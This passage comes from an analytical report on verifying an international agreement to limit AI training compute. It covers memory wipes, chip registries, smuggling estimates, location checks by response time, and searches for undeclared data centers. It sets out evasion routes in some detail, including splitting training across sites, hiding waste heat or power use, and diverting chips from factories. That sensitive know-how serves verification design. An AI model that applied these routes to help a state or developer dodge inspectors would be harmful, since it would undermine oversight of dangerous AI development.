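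Finally, the Verifier needs a clock that the Prover cannot influence. If the clock ran at half speed, a Prover would have two milliseconds to rebuild a value instead of one. Proofs of work have the same weakness. Capacity is speed multiplied by time, so a clock that ran 10% slow would hide about 10% of the machine's capacity. Cankaya wants a device under the Verifier's control to measure the times, and the network taps might also be able to do this.

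Settling all four points requires inspectors and physical barriers. Without them, a challenge is just another exchange of messages, and a Prover with extra hardware can answer it as well as an honest Prover can.

### Plans and tests for AI clusters

Cankaya treats memory challenges, which test what machines hold in memory, as an optional supplement to network taps. A coarse version would need only small changes to the taps, but telling one server's memory from another's could require an expensive probe on every server. Another open question Cankaya lists is what a Prover could do with storage that a wipe does not reach.

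AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Lifland, Dean, Larsen and others) gives memory wipes a larger role. It recommends that the United States and China agree to slow the race to superintelligence, and in its scenario they do so in 2029. The verification plan combines wipes with limits on how fast racks can exchange data. In a hidden training run, each rack would have to share its changes to the model's weights with the others. At 10 megabytes per second, sending a full update for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes about 28 hours. A daily wipe would interrupt the transfer, but up to 86% of the update could already have left the rack. Wiping every few hours would stop most of it, although training methods that send compressed updates could get more through.

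Amodo Design's first tests show that this is far from routine use. On a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, the engineers overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. They then measured how fast an Nvidia H200 and a server processor could generate filler. Nobody has timed a wipe of a full compute tray with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, but the engineers scaled up their results to estimate that it would take 43 minutes for the working memory alone and more than 24 hours with the disks included.

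The disks are slow to fill because a drive keeps up its advertised speed only briefly. A 1-terabyte drive rated at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 and took over an hour and a half to fill. The engineers may be able to fill several drives at once, and they are considering data centers that keep storage apart from the chips. All the memory that can exchange data, including the memory in network switches, has to be full at the same moment, or the Prover can move hidden data ahead of the wipe. The firm does not yet know how to wipe the memory in the switches.

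A working system also has to keep its own drivers and operating system in memory. Amodo Design expects to get this remainder below one gigabyte. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says all of the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. The post's author had recently recommended grants to organizations building this technology. The estimate seems optimistic for the memory checks, because nobody has yet shown that the timing works between neighboring servers.

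### The cost of keeping chips busy, or switching them off

Wiping working memory once a day would take 43 minutes, or 3% of a tray's time, plus the time to reload the models. Cankaya would accept a 10% overhead for verification. If wipes alone used all of it, the Verifier could order one about every seven hours. Cankaya's preferred limit of 1% would allow one every three days, which is too rare to interrupt the 28-hour transfer. If the wipes also covered disks, doing them daily would leave no time for other work.

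Proofs of work use electricity without producing anything useful. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load. If the idle 7% of a 100,000-chip cluster ran puzzles for 90 days, those 7,000 chips would use about 10.6 gigawatt-hours, worth roughly $850,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small next to the $3 billion price of the whole cluster's chips at $30,000 each. Under a pause, though, much more of the cluster would be idle. Running puzzles on the 64% share that Dean and Larsen's example company uses for capabilities research would take about 45 megawatts around the clock.

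For chips that will be idle for weeks, cutting the power and metering the supply makes more sense. A power meter reveals little about what a busy chip is computing, but a chip that is off should use no power. Suppose the meter could be wrong by one watt per chip. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure that Kimpson, Baker and Graham used for the A100, that error could hide about 2 × 10¹² operations per second, or 0.2% of an H100's peak speed. Across 7,000 chips and 90 days, the total is about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

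Switching chips off is impractical when they wait only seconds or minutes for the next customer. A Verifier could leave those chips on and watch them with a current sensor like Kimpson's. In five recordings made over five days, the signal of a model writing its answers stayed stable, and the detector wrongly flagged only 5 of 850 five-second windows. Each false alarm was the first window of a recording, so chips that start and stop often might set off many of them.

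A meter also reads zero if somebody has removed the chip. A puzzle or a memory challenge would expose this, because a missing chip cannot answer in time. If the chips are off, inspectors have to check the serial numbers or seal the racks to make sure the chips are not used to train a model at another site.

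## Counting and tracking the chips

Inspectors need a chip registry to check serial numbers against. It lists each AI chip with its owner and location. Chip logs, compute accounting and memory challenges all start from this registry, so they can't cover a chip that is missing from it. If the Prover compiled the registry alone, the registry would be no more trustworthy than the Prover's own list of training runs.

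But anyone with a cluster can start a training run, while only a few very large factories can make advanced chips. Inspectors who count the output of these factories get a total that does not depend on what the owners declare:

missing chips = chips made − chips confirmed with their owners − chips confirmed destroyed

The factory count therefore puts an upper limit on the number of missing chips.

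### From the factory to the owner

According to Shavit, efficient training requires chips of the 14-nanometer generation or better, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make them. An international consortium could watch these plants on behalf of all Verifiers, for instance by filming the key machines continuously. A state that wanted a secret plant would need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and other states could track who buys them.

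The leading chips come from even fewer places. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how many wafers (the silicon discs that carry the circuits) and how much memory and packaging capacity the main chip designers use. Taiwan's TSMC makes all the wafers and does all the packaging in these figures, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the data. Each chip needs a known amount of all three, so a Verifier could check a chip count based on one against a count based on another.

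Inspectors could miss diverted processors if they counted only wafers. A wafer has room for roughly 60 processors as large as the H100's, but some of them never work. If a factory reports 42 working processors per wafer when there are really 45, it can divert three from each wafer, or about 7% of its true output. Inspectors would have to count the individual processors, called dies, and make sure the rejects are destroyed.

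Other facilities then cut up the wafers and package the dies with memory. Shavit notes that these facilities are less concentrated than the plants, so the wafers and dies need a chain of custody. If any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its final buyer, the registry links the chip's permanent identity number to that buyer, who must report any later sale or damage.

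Owners could take working chips off the registry by falsely reporting them as broken. Shavit would have the consortium investigate when one owner loses many chips. A stricter rule would keep a chip on the registry until an inspector had seen its remains.

Shavit would test the registry through the same random inspections that read the chips' logs. These can reveal that an owner no longer has a registered chip, but not that a chip was never registered. To find unregistered chips, the inspector has to pick chips in the data center and look them up. If 1% of the chips at a site are unregistered, looking up 300 at random will find at least one unregistered chip about 95% of the time. Neither check covers chips in a building the inspector doesn't know about, so only the factory count would show that those chips are missing.

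### How many chips there are

No such registry exists, so the available figures are estimates. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million had been sold but were not yet in operation, and a registry would have to track those too.

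The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the last quarter:

| Chip designer | H100-equivalents sold, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

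Huawei's chips matter to a registry despite the company's small share of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much capacity as Nvidia in 2026. But even at the 2025 rate, a registry that left out Huawei's chips would miss more than 100,000 H100-equivalents every quarter. An agreement with China would therefore need a registry that covers more than Taiwan's factories.

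Epoch AI estimates that quarterly AI chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Shipments of Google's chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total sales have kept to that trend, they will come to about 33 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and bring the stock to about 53 million, all sold before any registry exists.

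Suppose a registry began in January 2027 and covered every new chip. If sales continued to grow at the same rate, the older chips would make up 39% of the stock after one year and 15% after two. This decline is only partly reassuring, because a hidden run of a given size needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. The registry would therefore have to include the older chips too, but the Verifier could check their owners' declarations only against sales records, not a factory count.

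Fortunately, a few well-known companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The rest of the chips would be harder to register. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the owners of a significant minority of chips only as "Other" and does not cover where chips are located. Most of the sales figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they exclude smaller manufacturers.

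How many chips China has depends on what one counts:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).
- About 10% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, while 72% has ended up in the United States.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the 20 million, by including smuggled chips and those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Its 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

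A registry that lists only owners would also show little about how many chips the leading American developers use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both rented nearly all of them. To enforce a limit on a developer's total training compute, the Verifier would also need the cloud companies' records of who used which chips and when.

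### How many chips escape export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions do not come with a registry, but they give some idea of how well governments can follow chips today. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine them significantly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares three estimates:

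| Estimate | Period | Smuggled H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The last two estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each of which counts as more than one H100, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. The estimates are closer when measured in number of chips, at 466,000 and 378,000.

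The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI found public allegations covering about 280,000 H100-equivalents and assumed these represent between 10% and 80% of the true amount. Taken at face value, this would put the total between 350,000 and 2.8 million. Epoch AI narrowed the range by discounting weaker allegations and averaging the result with a second estimate, made by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells.

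Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so discovering one more of that size would change the estimate a lot. The larger involves the American server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

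The other case is a missing-chips calculation for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, traced a complicated ownership structure behind Megaspeed with possible ties to China, but no court has established that the missing GPUs went there.

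In one smaller case, a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. Another broker ordered 2,400 chips, enough that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation. But an inspection can't show where chips will go afterward, and Epoch AI still lists these among the chips allegedly smuggled.

Trade statistics can also reveal missing shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. When C4ADS searched trade records for individual shipments of restricted chips through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, it found only 50, worth $13.4 million. Malaysia's trade minister said in 2025 that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

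Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A registry under a treaty should lose fewer chips to ordinary smugglers, because it would start with factory counts and have help from both governments, whereas selling restricted chips is not currently illegal in China. But a government that decided to hide chips would have far greater means than the brokers in these cases.

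### What a response time can show

A registry entry becomes wrong when someone moves the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech remedy in which inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, but inspectors would need access to every site. Location verification lets the Verifier check where chips are from a distance instead.

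A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably much closer than the limit.

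A Prover can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick answer therefore shows that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may come from a distant chip or a congested network. Combining the distance limits from several servers narrows the area, but usually not to a single building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as an advantage, because owners can reveal a chip's general location without giving its address. Inspectors would still need the address from the registry.

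The method works only if the private key has never left the chip. A Prover with a chip in Hong Kong could not pass the check by forwarding the server's question from Singapore, because the answer would arrive too late. But if the Prover had extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign the answer on time while the chip ran anywhere. The server also cannot check an unregistered chip, because it has no record of that chip's key.

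Dorsey notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that location checks based on response times have already been demonstrated on H100s. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location tracking. A version the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would give the government a year after enactment to require location verification before a covered chip is exported or transferred within a foreign country.

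By July 2026, a House committee had advanced a version of the bill, and the Senate was expected to add it to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks. Congress had still not passed the chip bill in November, when Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called for quick action, as IANS reported in *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

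The draft would accept inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength as evidence. A company's statement is just another message from the Prover, and a chip's report of its own location is much weaker than a signed and timed answer. Supporters say software on existing hardware could track chips, which would matter for the tens of millions already sold.

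The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that people from Nvidia, one of the association's members, had privately said they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Foster plans to propose a stricter law under which an advanced GPU would need a valid license before it could connect.

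If passed, the Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips. It could make smuggling harder, but it would not help a Verifier check developers in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

### What a 1% error amounts to

Suppose a registry misses only 1% of the chips, which would be far more accurate than any estimate available today. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 1% is 200,000 chips, the capacity of the largest AI data center in the world in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 35% utilization, in a year these chips could do

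(2 × 10⁵) × 10¹⁵ × (365 × 86,400) × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is 22 times California's threshold and nearly 60 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The next table applies the same assumptions to other errors.

| Share missing from the registry | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling | 660,000 | 7.3 × 10²⁷ | 5 days |
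| 1% | 200,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 17 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 5 months |
| 0.045% | 9,000 | 10²⁶ | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 years |

To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, the registry could miss no more than about one chip in 2,200. With a stock of 53 million chips, it could miss only one in 5,900. The registry has to become more accurate as the industry grows, even if the limit on training compute stays the same.

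Simple bookkeeping mistakes can cause much larger errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its ownership data because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category (*Changelog*, 2026). The mistake had raised the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. In a treaty registry, such double counting could hide missing chips. If the registry listed 200,000 chips twice and left out another 200,000, its total would still match the factory count. Unique identity numbers would prevent this if inspectors compared them as well as the totals.

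The danger also depends on who has the missing chips. If the 200,000 reflect clerical errors at thousands of sites, nobody can easily use them for one large training run. Some smuggled chips are similarly scattered, since many Chinese dealers sell only dozens a month. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases each involve tens of thousands of chips, and a Verifier could not tell from the total number missing whether somebody had gathered them in one place. Training a large model with them would take a site with enough power and cooling, which inspectors could look for.

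## Searching for undeclared data centers

Counting chips at the factory can show that some are missing, but someone still has to find them. Baker and colleagues list this task as subgoal 2B, establishing that there are no undeclared clusters. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades, and they learned how hard it is from a country whose declared material was all accounted for.

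### Correct declarations and complete ones

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha and correctly confirmed that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same center. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the Gulf War, when they had much wider powers.

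The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from 1972 and is meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material promptly. In practice, inspectors mostly checked that states' declarations were correct. The Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which the agency's board approved in 1997, lets inspectors look for omissions too. A state that adopts it also reports on its uranium mines, its enrichment research and its factories for centrifuge parts. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium.

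For a state with only the standard agreement, the IAEA concludes each year that "declared" nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the Protocol is also in force and a broad evaluation finds no sign of undeclared activity, the agency can conclude that "all" nuclear material remained in peaceful use, though this is a judgment from evidence rather than a proof.

Inspectors looking for undeclared data centers would have less to find than nuclear inspectors do. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, whereas a data center gives off heat only while it runs, and the finished model fits on a few disks.

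Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguish IAEA safeguards, which check that a state's civilian nuclear programs really are civilian, from arms control, in which states check one another's compliance with negotiated limits. Writers on AI often confuse the two. The methods for finding hidden data centers come largely from safeguards, but an agreement between the United States and China would have to apply them to a rival government and its military.

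### A zero-knowledge proof for warheads

Nuclear researchers have also designed a zero-knowledge proof for physical objects. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston showed how a state could prove that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design.

Inspectors first need a warhead they trust, such as one picked at random from a deployed missile. They then send neutrons through this reference warhead and through the item they want to test. Detectors behind each object count the neutrons that get through, which would normally produce an image of the secret design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with a count in advance. If the host expects 1,200 neutrons at one detector and the agreed total is 5,000, it loads 3,800. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspectors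 see a blank image.

The host could try to pass off a fake by loading one set of detectors to match it. But the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which object. Half the time, the altered set goes behind the reference warhead and produces a visible error. A host that cheats every time has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten rounds.

The protocol authenticates only the warheads that the host presents. A state could submit 1,000 genuine warheads and keep another 200 in a bunker, and the test results would be the same as if those 200 did not exist. Similarly, even a perfect proof of training cannot reveal runs that the Prover leaves out.

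A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has great difficulty showing that no team anywhere in the country is doing a certain kind of work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. Verification regimes therefore check a state's declarations and also search for omissions from them. They can also use compute accounting to limit how much compute is left for secret projects, but Harack and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if the state also makes chips in secret.

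### Searching from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalogue of ten ways to detect unauthorized training or data centers. Five do not need the suspected state's permission, three need access to its sites, and two (location tracking and automatic reporting by chips) need the cooperation of chipmakers. The table covers the methods most useful for finding undeclared sites and adds two that Baker and colleagues emphasize, interviews and national intelligence.

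| Method | What it could reveal | Does it need the state's consent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal imagery | Construction, cooling equipment, waste heat | No | Underground or disguised sites |
| Power records | Large unexplained consumption | No, though meters on the grid would | Sites with their own power supply |
| Customs data | Imports beyond what declared sites need | No | Chips made at home, older chips |
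| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | No | Shell companies |
| National intelligence | Plans, communications, locations | No | Counterintelligence, and evidence that is hard to share |
| Whistleblowers | Any part of a violation | No, but they work better with it | Small, loyal teams |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies, or deliberate disclosures | Yes | Staff who lie well |
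| Short-notice inspections | What is inside a suspect building | Yes | Inspectors must know where to look |

A site's visibility depends on its size. The 37,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would draw 26 megawatts, and the whole site might need 50 once the other server hardware and cooling are included. Nearly all of this power turns into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because this heat is hard to mask, but they note that a state could pump it into a large body of water. A modest river could supply the flow needed to carry away 50 megawatts, which is about 1.2 tonnes per second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius.

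Power records would probably show a 50-megawatt load, but not whether it came from a data center, since factories and mines use that much too. The records only need to identify buildings worth investigating, so they can be less precise than a meter used to measure computing inside a declared data center. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that a state could hide a data center inside a power plant, where outsiders would have trouble telling how much electricity it used.

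Public documents help locate data centers in countries that publish them. Epoch AI maps American data centers from satellite images, building permits and local legal documents, and estimates their cost and power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The method's success in the United States indicates little about how well it would work against a state determined to hide a data center, because most of these companies are not trying to hide from a foreign inspector, and a government would not publish permits for a secret project.

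Customs and financial records are better at exposing purchases by companies than by governments. The 37,000 chips would cost about $1.1 billion at $30,000 each, and a bank might well report such a purchase. Wasil and colleagues cite an American case in which a single bank report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million. But a government that buys from a domestic chipmaker in its own currency doesn't need to use a foreign bank or bring the chips across a border.

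Baker and colleagues report that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each would have strong reason to watch the other, and smaller countries could rely on their monitoring. However, a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a hidden data center, and other countries may not believe an accusation without that evidence.

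Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods can show in broad terms what a state is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. For subgoal 2B, this general information is a large part of what the Verifier needs. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about satellite images, which they class as supplementary because a state could evade them even if analysts made no mistakes. But evading one method can expose a project to another. A state might put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies have built underwater data centers, and someone at the contractor might reveal the project.

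### Inspections at short notice

Inspectors can confirm or rule out what satellite analysts suspect, but only if the state lets them in. Arms control treaties set different terms for access. New START, between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers if it entered into force. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

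The quality of the leads matters more than the number of inspections. Suppose satellite images and power records narrow the search to 1,000 buildings in a country that could house a 50-megawatt cluster, and one of them contains one. Inspectors who visited 18 of these buildings at random would have a 1.8% chance of finding the cluster. If an informant narrowed the list to 30, they would have a 60% chance with 18 visits.

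Inspectors also have to look for hidden clusters inside declared data centers. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting them during construction, to make sure they have no concealed rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. This would be much easier at new sites than at the hundreds already running.

States have reasons to refuse inspections even when they are complying with an agreement, which makes a refusal hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors treat a refusal to cooperate as a likely sign of a violation. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq through the 1990s partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack him. Many governments took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but investigators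 found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

A refusal should therefore raise suspicion only as far as honest states are less likely to refuse. Suppose that 90% of cheats would refuse an inspection of a military site, and so would 40% of honest states. A Verifier who starts with a 20% suspicion should raise it to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%

If the agreement limited what inspectors could see, fewer honest states would refuse inspections, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating. If only 5% of honest states refused, the figure would be 82%.

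Even a list of sites can be sensitive, because militaries that depend on AI chips may not want a rival to know where all the chips are. Harack and colleagues think monitoring equipment could be designed to confirm what hidden chips are doing without revealing their location. Baker and colleagues are less worried about disclosure and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

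### People who know about the project

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might disclose the project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports on well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers.

If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, a team the size of GPT-4's would have a 76% chance of producing at least one report, and a team of 50 would have a 22% chance. Assuming independence makes whistleblowing look more reliable than it is. A state would choose loyal people, watch them closely and perhaps threaten their families, so the true figures could be much lower.

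The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections alongside software and hardware mechanisms. Wasil and colleagues also propose rewards and anonymous ways to report. They cite as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received a total of $83 million.

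That program works within one country, under courts that can protect the person who reports. A Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese military project to an American agency would face far greater danger, and so might an American who did the reverse. Baker and colleagues therefore want the Prover to accept a formal program in which inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a manager could not single out someone for requesting a meeting. Employees could also see some of what their employer had declared, so they could tell if a cluster was missing.

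Interviews can catch people who do not intend to disclose anything, because inspectors can ask several employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews far more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. The *AI 2040* plan, by contrast, cites lie detectors as one reason to be confident that no secret project would remain by 2040.

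All of these methods become weaker as AI systems take over engineering work and secret projects need fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect that some humans would still have to lead a project and run its buildings. They also suggest that AI systems doing the engineering could be required to report violations. A state would have to train its own models to report on it, but removing that behavior would at least involve people who might reveal the violation.

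### Training spread over many sites

Size thresholds work only if a large run needs a large building. Suppose a Prover splits the 37,000 chips among 20 sites. Each site would have about 1,850 chips and draw 2.5 megawatts, which would not stand out in a city. If an agreement required declarations only from sites with at least 5,000 chips, the Prover would not have to declare any of the 20, although together they could do the whole 10²⁶ FLOP run.

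More sites give the Verifier more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the Verifier has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. But each site accounts for only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold. To prove a violation, the Verifier would have to connect the site it found to the others, perhaps through the traffic between them, since the sites have to share model updates.

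How much efficiency a developer loses by decentralizing training is still uncertain. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the loss will be very small, and conclude that verification must cover small data centers as well as large ones. This is the safer assumption for a treaty meant to last, but it greatly increases the number of places to inspect. Baker and colleagues expect decentralized training to weaken satellite imagery and site inspections the most. Tracking chips from the factory would still work, and so would whistleblower programs, since more sites require more staff.

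Another approach would make hidden chips useless, so the Verifier would not have to find them. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, each chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation that its owner is complying. The chips would have to resist tampering by a state, and no current chip can be relied on to do that. Whoever signs the confirmations could also switch off another country's data centers, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action. Chips already in use would lack the feature, so the Verifier would still have to find them.

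### How much a state could hide

The most detailed public estimates of hidden capacity come from the AI Futures Project's work on the US–Chinese deal in its *AI 2040* scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group thinks governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centers and sales records lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, write that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that states could declare.

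Suppose China prepared competently for a year before the deal and the United States enforced it competently. China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the same group. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery.

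One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. The table shows what each amount could do at 35% of peak speed.

| Case | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 17 days |
| Branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 7 days |
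| Median before later detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2 days |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1 day |

The plan treats a secret project with 500,000 chips as a fairly minor concern because open projects would have far more. About half of the 200 million chips would be used for AI research in the open, which is 200 for every chip in the secret project. If progress depends mainly on computing, the secret project should fall far behind. The plan also describes a project of this size as very likely to be discovered eventually, though with less confidence.

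Some readers found this too reassuring. One pointed out that a human brain may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as one H100. On that view, 1.5 million chips would be more than enough to build something dangerous, however many chips others had. The authors replied that this strengthens the case for their plan, which restricts new algorithms because ideas leak to secret projects, and lets the open projects expand their computing because chips do not leak. The same reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. The post does not settle this, and it says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

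Outnumbering the hidden chips creates another risk. Tom Davidson, another critic, called the plan's growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Limiting the total stock would avoid this, but the same 500,000 hidden chips would then be a larger share of the world's computing.

A state with 500,000 hidden chips could do about 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, 55 times California's threshold. This would violate a cap set at that threshold whether or not the state was falling behind open projects. Plan A can tolerate a secret project of this size because it aims to keep such a project from winning a race, but a Verifier cannot certify a national total if a project that large could go undetected.

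### How much assurance is enough

No search will find every possible site, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how talks on banning all nuclear tests stalled in early 1963, partly over this question. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty reached later that year banned tests everywhere except underground.

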